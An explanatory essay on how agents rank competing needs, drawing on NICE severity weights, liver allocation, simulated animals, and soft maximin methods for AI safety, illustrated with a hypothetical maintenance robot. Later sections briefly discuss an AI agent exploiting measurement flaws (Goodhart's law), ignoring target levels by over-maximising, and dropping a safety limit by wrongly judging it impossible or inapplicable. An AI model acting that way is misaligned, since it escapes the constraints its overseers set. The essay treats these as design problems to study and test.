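Health services that rank treatments by benefit often add a correction for severe needs. The best-documented example comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health.

In 2009 NICE began to give extra weight to treatments that extend life for people close to death. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* traces this change to public anger over refusals to fund expensive drugs, such as the breast cancer drug Herceptin in 2005. In January 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life weight with a broader weight for severity, as the University of Sheffield's *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* explains.

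*A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) sets out two measures of severity. *Absolute shortfall* is the number of QALYs that patients can expect to lose over the rest of their lives under current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. *Proportional shortfall* is that loss as a fraction of the QALYs those other people can expect. Both measures give less weight to later years.

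The multipliers are 1.2 and 1.7, according to Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues in *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* reports that patients qualify for the 1.2 multiplier if they lose 85% to 95% of their expected QALYs, or 12 to 18 QALYs, and for the 1.7 multiplier if they lose more. NICE uses whichever measure shows the greater severity.

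| Patient (invented figures) | QALYs expected without the illness | QALYs expected with it | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 22 | 3 | 19 | 86% | 1.7 |
| Older | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 90% | 1.2 |

The younger patient qualifies for the higher multiplier because of the number of QALYs lost. The older patient has too few QALYs left to lose that many, but still qualifies because of the proportion lost.

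*NICE's new methods* points out that such multipliers in effect raise the price that NICE will pay. If the limit is £20,000 per QALY, a multiplier of 1.7 raises it to £34,000. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Gorrod and Dunning, 2026) notes that NICE intended the 2022 change to be cost-neutral. The size of the weights is still open to debate. A report on NICE's public dialogue recommended testing whether the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 match what people value. A 2026 NICE consultation also considered how a new way of scoring quality of life would affect the number of decisions that qualify.

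Suppose the maintenance robot multiplies the index of any need with a deficit of at least 80 by a weight of 1.7, and estimates the joint's rate from the hours of repair remaining. The joint's index rises from 640 to 1088. The robot charges for one hour and then starts the repair, two hours earlier than it would without the weight. It finishes after hour 11, with charge at 80 and dust at 85. Without the weight, it finished after hour 13, with both at about 65. Starting earlier therefore leaves the robot less margin if the repair overruns.

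The robot still doesn't work on the broken mast, because 1.7 times zero is zero. Even if an hour of work there removed 0.01 points, the mast's index would be only 1.7. But the weight reduces the margin for error. The robot would now choose the mast over charging if it mistakenly estimated the rate at about 7 points an hour, compared with 12 before.

However, a weight doesn't help if the robot looks only one hour ahead, because the joint then also scores zero. To help a need wrongly scored at zero, a designer has to use a remedy that doesn't multiply the score. Such a remedy may also bring the mast back into consideration, because the robot can't distinguish the joint's zero from the mast's.

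### Guarantees, reserved shares and waiting time

A minimum guarantee requires every need to be met to at least a set level. If the robot must bring every deficit under 70 before it does anything else, and starts with the largest, it goes to the mast and stays there until its battery runs out. Arrow's objection applies here too. If an hour's work there removed 0.01 points, the robot would need 3,000 hours to meet the guarantee.

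A guarantee is safer when it covers only needs that the agent can relieve with an acceptable amount of effort. The UK liver scheme comes close to this. It puts super-urgent patients, who would not live long without a transplant, ahead of everyone ranked by benefit, but they must first meet the criteria for joining the list. A sensible guarantee for the robot would be to charge whenever the battery is close to empty and the dock works. A similar guarantee for the joint would get the repair done, but only if the robot judged the effort over the whole ten hours.

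Guaranteeing effort instead of a result limits how much can be wasted. The liver scheme does this for patients with variant syndromes, such as intractable itching. The usual measures of liver failure don't reflect these patients' need for a transplant well. The scheme offers one liver in ten, chosen at random, to this group first. By September 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant had directed 491 of 4,910 livers to the group, excluding those offered during the first wave of the pandemic or only to children's centres. Patients with variant syndromes made up a similar share of new adults on the non-urgent list, 9% to 10%, both in the years just before the change and in 2024–25. But a reserved share doesn't guarantee a short wait. One patient in the joint statement, who was listed because of itching and had a less common blood group, waited two years.

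If the robot reserved a tenth of its time for needs that it neglects when it follows its index, it could waste no more than that tenth on the mast. It has plenty of spare time for this, and it would find out if the mast ever started to respond. But single reserved hours would never repair the joint. The robot would have to combine them into one ten-hour block in every hundred hours. It would have to start each block with charge below 60 and dust below 50 so that neither reached total failure during the work.

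Priority can also increase with waiting time. The liver scheme uses waiting time to order patients within its most urgent groups, where they already have similar claims. Waiting time is less suitable as a general rule, because patients whose health declines quickly may die before they have waited long enough to get priority. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* calls waiting time inherently flawed and proposes using benefit scores instead.

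For the robot, the effect depends on how the index accounts for waiting. If each hour of waiting adds 10 to a need's index, a need that scores zero overtakes one that scores 640 after 64 hours. The robot then eventually works on the joint, but also on the mast. If waiting multiplies the index instead, say by 1 plus a hundredth of the hours waited, the mast stays at zero. If the mast improved by 0.01 points an hour, its index would take more than seven years to reach 640. But the robot would never work on a joint that it had wrongly scored at zero.

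An added bonus should also last until the repair is finished. If the robot resets the bonus after one hour of service, it will start the joint repair and then abandon the work. Work on the mast never finishes, so the designer also needs to set a time limit on the bonus, such as the ten hours that the joint repair should take.

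## Tests in simulated agents and the case for protecting the worst-served objective

Researchers can put simulated agents through thousands of lives and change only how the agents choose, whereas nobody can run a transplant waiting list twice to compare two rules. Humphrys's house robot was one such test, though the robot could obtain the reward for every drive. Some other simulations come closer to the problem of needs that an agent cannot meet, or can meet only with great effort.

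### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a simulated world in which an animal has to find food and water, stay clean, avoid predators and cliffs, return to its den at night and mate. The animal's score is the number of times it mates before it dies. Tyrrell tested five ways of choosing actions, each in about 6,600 runs spread over four versions of the world.

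In the drive model, the strongest drive takes control and the animal does whatever suits that drive best. In Tyrrell's first version, thirst had a strength of 0.95 times the water deficit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drive to mate had a fixed strength of 0.80 whether or not a mate was in sight. By these formulas, thirst could not interrupt a fruitless search for a mate until the water deficit passed 0.84.

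Tyrrell watched this animal and saw it walk past good food and water whenever another drive was in control. It also dithered between needs, and it often abandoned a sequence such as approaching and courting a mate before the last step. He traced these faults to drives that ignored opportunity, meaning what the animal could usefully do where it was. In the second version, the strength of thirst became

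$$0.95\,d\,(1+s),$$

where $d$ is the water deficit and $s$ is how strongly the animal perceives or remembers water. This has the same form as Khan's formula of 2025. Tyrrell explains why he did not use something simpler. If he had added $d$ and $s$, an animal that had just drunk its fill would still want water whenever it saw some. If he had multiplied them, an animal dying of thirst would stop looking for water as soon as none was in view.

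The new formula, like Khan's, would send the maintenance robot back to its mast, because a need keeps its full strength even when no relief is in view. Tyrrell's new formula for mating would work better here, because most of the drive's strength depends on opportunity. The drive's strength is 0.30 when no mate is in sight and up to 0.92 when one is available.

| Mechanism | How the animal chooses | Average number of matings |
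|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | every need rates every action, with penalties for delay and uncertainty | 8.31 |
| Drive model, second version | the strongest drive takes control | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | one winner at each level, from needs down to actions | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | pressure builds up while a need goes unserved | 2.71 |
| Maes | activation spreads through a network of actions | 0.25 |

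Tyrrell gives no score for the first version of the drive model, so his results do not show how many matings the animal gained by taking account of opportunity.

The clearest case of fixation came from the mechanism based on Konrad Lorenz's model of animal behaviour, in which the urge to act builds up like water in a tank. When the simulated animal had no chance to mate for a long time, the pressure to mate grew until it outweighed everything else, including escape from predators. Tyrrell had to cap the pressure. A robot that adds a bonus for every hour a need has waited would have the same problem.

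Tyrrell's most successful mechanism supports ranking by expected improvement, but it also shows how such a ranking can fail. Tyrrell started from a design by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton and added penalties for actions whose benefits were distant or unlikely. Without the penalties, the animal kept moving and never ate or mated, so it always scored zero. With severe penalties, a starving animal would not approach food it could clearly see. Tyrrell then made the penalties milder and changed how the mechanism combined the ratings from different needs. The final score reflects all these features, so it does not measure the value of the penalties alone.

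Tyrrell also describes a situation in which worst-first and the priority index both choose wrongly, because one deficit will become fatal sooner than the other. Suppose a deficit of 100 is fatal, and an animal's food deficit is 95 and grows by 1 an hour, while its water deficit is 90 and grows by 10. An hour of eating leaves the food deficit 30 points lower than it would otherwise be, and an hour of drinking leaves the water deficit 20 points lower. Worst-first chooses food, and so does the index, by 2850 to 1800. The animal dies of thirst within the hour. If it had drunk first, it would still have had four hours to eat.

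### A simpler agent in the same world

Tyrrell set his mechanisms' parameters by hand and warned that small differences in score were weak evidence. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson later tested a simpler agent in Tyrrell's simulation. Her agent had a fixed order of priorities, and each drive acted only when triggered, for example by a nearby predator or a needed resource within reach.

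| World | Bryson's agent | Tyrrell's best mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 |
| Standard, with scarce food | 8.17 | 4.77 |

Across the first four worlds combined, the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when Bryson made food scarce in all four. Scarce food makes hunger harder to relieve, so this test comes closest to testing a drive that takes a lot of effort to reduce. Tyrrell's mechanism makes a hungry animal more inclined to search for food, while an early version of Bryson's agent ate when food was available and otherwise moved on. That may explain the difference, but Bryson did not test it separately. Both researchers had tuned their agents in Tyrrell's original worlds, where food was more plentiful.

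### Why an AI system might favour its worst-served objective

In AI safety, an objective may stand for a human value or for one person's interests. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* that no single objective should dominate in such cases. Nobody can say exactly how much privacy is worth a given gain in convenience, so a cautious agent avoids a very bad result on either. If the objectives belong to different people, this also treats them more fairly.

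Their other argument concerns Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent that pushes one score very high is likely to exploit flaws in how its designers measure it. An agent that has to do reasonably well on every objective doesn't push any single score as hard.

The case for protecting the worst-served objective is stronger when the alternative is to rank objectives by how much the agent expects to improve them. An agent that ranks them this way may neglect privacy because it underestimates its ability to protect it. Its other scores may then rise, so the error can look like good performance. Ranking objectives only by how badly each is doing avoids this error because it doesn't rely on the agent's forecasts.

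Strict maximin would often leave an agent with many objectives unable to act, so Smith and colleagues look for softer functions. The agent estimates a value $x_i$ for each objective under each action, transforms the values, and chooses the action with the largest sum $\sum_i f(x_i)$. Their most successful function, *split-function exp-log loss aversion* (SFELLA), is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(cx+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-cx} & \text{if } x \le 0,\end{cases}$$

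where $c$ sets the scale. Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for exponentially more. They tested three other functions:

- ELA uses $1 - e^{-cx}$ throughout, so gains beyond about 1 add almost nothing.
- LELA adds $cx$ to that, so large gains continue to count.
- SEBA leaves the performance objective as $cx$ and gives the safety objective $-(cx)^2$, which is the squared cost used for the robot, apart from a constant.

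### Bottles, boxes and doors

The test worlds are small grids in which an agent has a task to complete and a side effect to avoid. In two of them, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one if it carries two at once. A dropped bottle breaks permanently in BreakableBottles, while in UnbreakableBottles the agent can pick it up again. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box without pushing it into a corner, and in Doors, it should close the doors behind it.

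Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a plain sum and with TLO<sup>A</sup>, a method by Peter Vamplew and colleagues that first brings the safety objective up to a threshold and then pursues the task. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The scores below are averages during learning, with the original rewards. They combine both objectives, with a heavy weight on the side effect.

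| World | SFELLA | SEBA | Plain sum | TLO<sup>A</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 28.71 | 28.76 | 27.09 |
| Doors | 4.38 | −0.48 | −0.47 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | −14.98 | −14.97 | 10.76 |

After learning, the best of the new functions and TLO<sup>A</sup> performed almost equally well. SFELLA's advantage was therefore that it learned faster and with fewer mistakes, which matters for an agent that learns in the real world. These results do not show that SFELLA leads to a better final balance between objectives. The advantage in BreakableBottles also disappeared when the researchers transformed individual rewards instead of the agent's learned values.

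The results depended heavily on the scale of the safety reward. Multiplying it by ten in Sokoban raised SFELLA's score from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above that of TLO<sup>A</sup>. But multiplying it by 100 in BreakableBottles reduced SFELLA's score from 6.54 to −3.49.

An agent can achieve both objectives in all four worlds, so none of them begins with a hopeless objective. Breaking a bottle creates one, because the agent cannot undo the damage. But the published scores cover whole episodes, so they do not show how agents behaved after a breakage.

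### What SFELLA does with a broken mast

We can apply SFELLA to the maintenance robot. Smith and colleagues designed their functions for values mostly between −3 and 3, so we let a deficit of 100 correspond to $x = -3$, with $c = 1$. The table gives $f(x)$ for each drive's deficit an hour from now.

| Action | Contact | Charge | Dust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the mast | −19.1 | −5.8 | −1.9 | −26.8 |
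| Charge | −19.1 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −23.3 |
| Clean | −19.1 | −5.8 | −0.2 | −25.1 |

The robot chooses to charge. Contact contributes the largest number in every row, but that number is the same in each, so it doesn't affect the choice. A soft maximin function like this can protect badly served needs without letting a need that no action can change determine the choice.

It has less margin for error than the squared cost. The robot would go to the mast if it wrongly expected to remove more than about 6.4 points an hour there, compared with about 13 under the squared cost. The margin also shrinks quickly if the scale is wrong. If a deficit of 100 corresponded to $x = -18$, removing a hundredth of a point at the mast would outweigh an hour of charging. Smith and colleagues note that values in their test worlds varied much more widely than the functions were designed for, so this is a realistic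 danger.

### Agents that need enough, but not too much

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents nine small grid worlds (eight main tests and a simple warm-up) to test whether an agent can handle needs with a target level. In the homeostasis tests, an agent loses points if it eats or drinks too little or too much. Other worlds add gold and silver to collect, food that regrows only if the agent leaves enough of it, or a food tile that two agents must share.

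He trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning methods, each in three configurations, for about a million steps per trial. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and two agents that do not learn, one that acts at random and one that follows hand-written rules. These are the average scores when the layout of the world changed between episodes.

| World | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
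|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food (warm-up) | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | −3.81 | 19.16 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Regrowing food | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food, drink and gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
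| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Shared food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The trained agents did well when more food was always better, but did about as badly as random movement when they had to stay at a target level. The hand-written rules scored well on the same homeostasis tests, so it was possible to meet the needs. In the world with regrowing food, the random agent did best because it took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

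GPT-4o-mini had only one trial in each world and is far weaker than current models, so its scores are weak evidence about language models in general. In BioBlue, a related set of tests, Pihlakas and two colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in language models. They report that in some scenarios the models ignored a target level and kept maximising the quantity, rather than simply becoming incoherent.

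An agent that ignores a target and keeps pursuing more fails differently from one that fixates on a need nothing can relieve. None of the nine worlds starts with an impossible need, or with a severe need that takes much more effort to relieve than the rest. The food-and-drink worlds are relevant to neglect, since an agent can fail there by serving one need and forgetting the other. The world with regrowing food comes closest to an impossible need, because food never returns once it is all gone. But only food counts toward the score there, so an agent that keeps searching for it neglects nothing else.

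### Limits that should not compete with drives

Some objectives may not belong in a ranking. Suppose the maintenance robot must stay off a path that visitors use, and its designer treats this limit as another drive with a squared cost. While the robot stays off the path, the deficit and the slope of the cost curve are both zero, so the index gives the limit no weight. Comparing exact costs helps only a little, because an hour of charging is worth 1248 and the robot would accept a breach of almost 50 points to get it.

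Another danger of ranking by ease of improvement is that the robot can in effect drop the limit because it estimates, perhaps mistakenly, that the limit is too hard to meet. If the robot is already on the path, with a deficit of 60, and estimates that an hour of effort would reduce the breach by only 1 point, the limit's index is 60, so charging, cleaning and most other jobs come first.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) make a similar objection about advanced AI systems in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*. They argue that when a constraint applies, gains on softer preferences should not compensate for breaking it, so a helpful answer does not excuse a violation of privacy. On this view, the agent first removes every action that would break a constraint and then ranks the rest, which it can still do with the priority index.

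Tyrrell's animal gives a practical reason to handle limits this way. To avoid a cliff, the animal only needs to rule out certain moves. In the drive model, however, a nearby cliff produced a drive of strength 0.98, which usually took full control and sent the animal straight away from the cliff. In one of Tyrrell's examples, such an animal goes south when west was also safe and led to food. His best mechanism chooses west, although it treats the cliff as a strong reason against a move rather than an absolute ban.

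Pihlakas prefers a mixture in which an agent could compromise slightly on many safety objectives, with a penalty that rises steeply as the violation grows. Other safety objectives would take priority over performance but still compete with one another. This avoids deadlock when two safety objectives conflict, but it also lets a large enough benefit outweigh a small violation. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit. A robot can reasonably exceed a noise limit by a decibel to avoid an accident, but few people would want it to accept even a small risk of crushing someone to clean faster.

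### What to do when a limit cannot be met

A strict limit can cause the same fixation as a minimum guarantee. If the designer requires the robot to stay in radio contact, a snapped mast may make that impossible. A robot that responds by getting as close as it can to meeting the requirement will keep working on the mast for as long as the work helps at all.

Limits on what an agent does are easier to satisfy than requirements about the state of the world. The robot can usually obey "do not enter the path" by standing still, but it may be unable to obey "stay in contact" whatever it does. A requirement about the state of the world therefore needs a fallback that the designer has chosen in advance.

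The fallback could be to stop or to ask a person. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask when the loss-averse function rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan. The agent does not need to ask if both methods agree, even on doing nothing. Zhou and colleagues go further by having the agent compare a wider set of actions from the start, including asking for clarification, refusing, requesting confirmation and passing a decision to a human.

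Neither stopping nor asking is always possible. The robot cannot call anyone without its mast, and its battery will run down if it stops completely. A better fallback would let it charge, clean and check the mast occasionally, while suspending any work that requires supervision until a repair crew arrives.

A fallback should also give the agent less freedom than it had before. If the robot could declare a limit impossible, ignore it and carry on as usual, any overestimate of the difficulty would favour its other drives. If it must instead reduce its activity and ask for help, some work is lost through the same mistake, but the protection remains. As Zhou and colleagues emphasise, the agent still has to recognise which limits apply, and it could drop a limit by wrongly deciding that it does not apply.

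### Five tests for an agent with drives

A designer can build the missing tests around the maintenance robot. The robot should go through all five tests with the same settings, because fixing one failure can cause another. For example, an optimistic minimum of 1 point an hour brought the robot back to its working dock but sent it back to the broken mast too.

The designer should look at the worst runs as well as the average. Pihlakas saw trained agents that did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

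The test of a drive that takes many hours to reduce uses a fault whose deficit starts at 80, falls by 1 point per hour of work, and does not grow. Its index is at most 80, and charging or cleaning always ranks higher, so a robot that follows the plain index neglects the fault, as it neglected the loose panel. Yet the robot has enough spare time to clear the fault in about 120 hours.

| Test | Set-up | Measure | Sign of failure |
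|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless drive | Contact stays at 100 whatever the robot does. In a second run, an hour at the mast removes 0.01 points. | Hours spent at the mast, and average charge and dust deficits compared with a run that has no contact drive | The robot spends more time at the mast than its planned retries allow, or its other deficits are clearly higher than in the comparison run. |
| Expensive severe drive | The fault described above | Hours until the fault is cleared, and total cost compared with the best timetable | The deficit is still 80 after several hundred hours, although the robot had time to spare. |
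| Drive that becomes solvable again | A crew mends the mast at a time the robot cannot predict. | Hours from the repair to the first successful attempt, together with hours spent on failed attempts before it | The robot never tries again, or finds the repair quickly only because it never left the mast. |
| False estimate | The dock works, but the robot begins by rating it at 0.6 points an hour. In a second run, it rates the broken mast at 20. | Hours until the estimate is close to the true rate, and the highest charge deficit along the way | The battery goes flat beside a working dock, or the estimate for the mast stays high after repeated failures. |
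| Long job | The joint needs ten unbroken hours of repair. In a second run, it needs a hundred, but the robot expects ten. | Whether the robot finishes, hours lost to abandoned attempts, and the highest charge deficit during the work | The robot never starts, keeps starting without finishing, or works until its battery is flat. |
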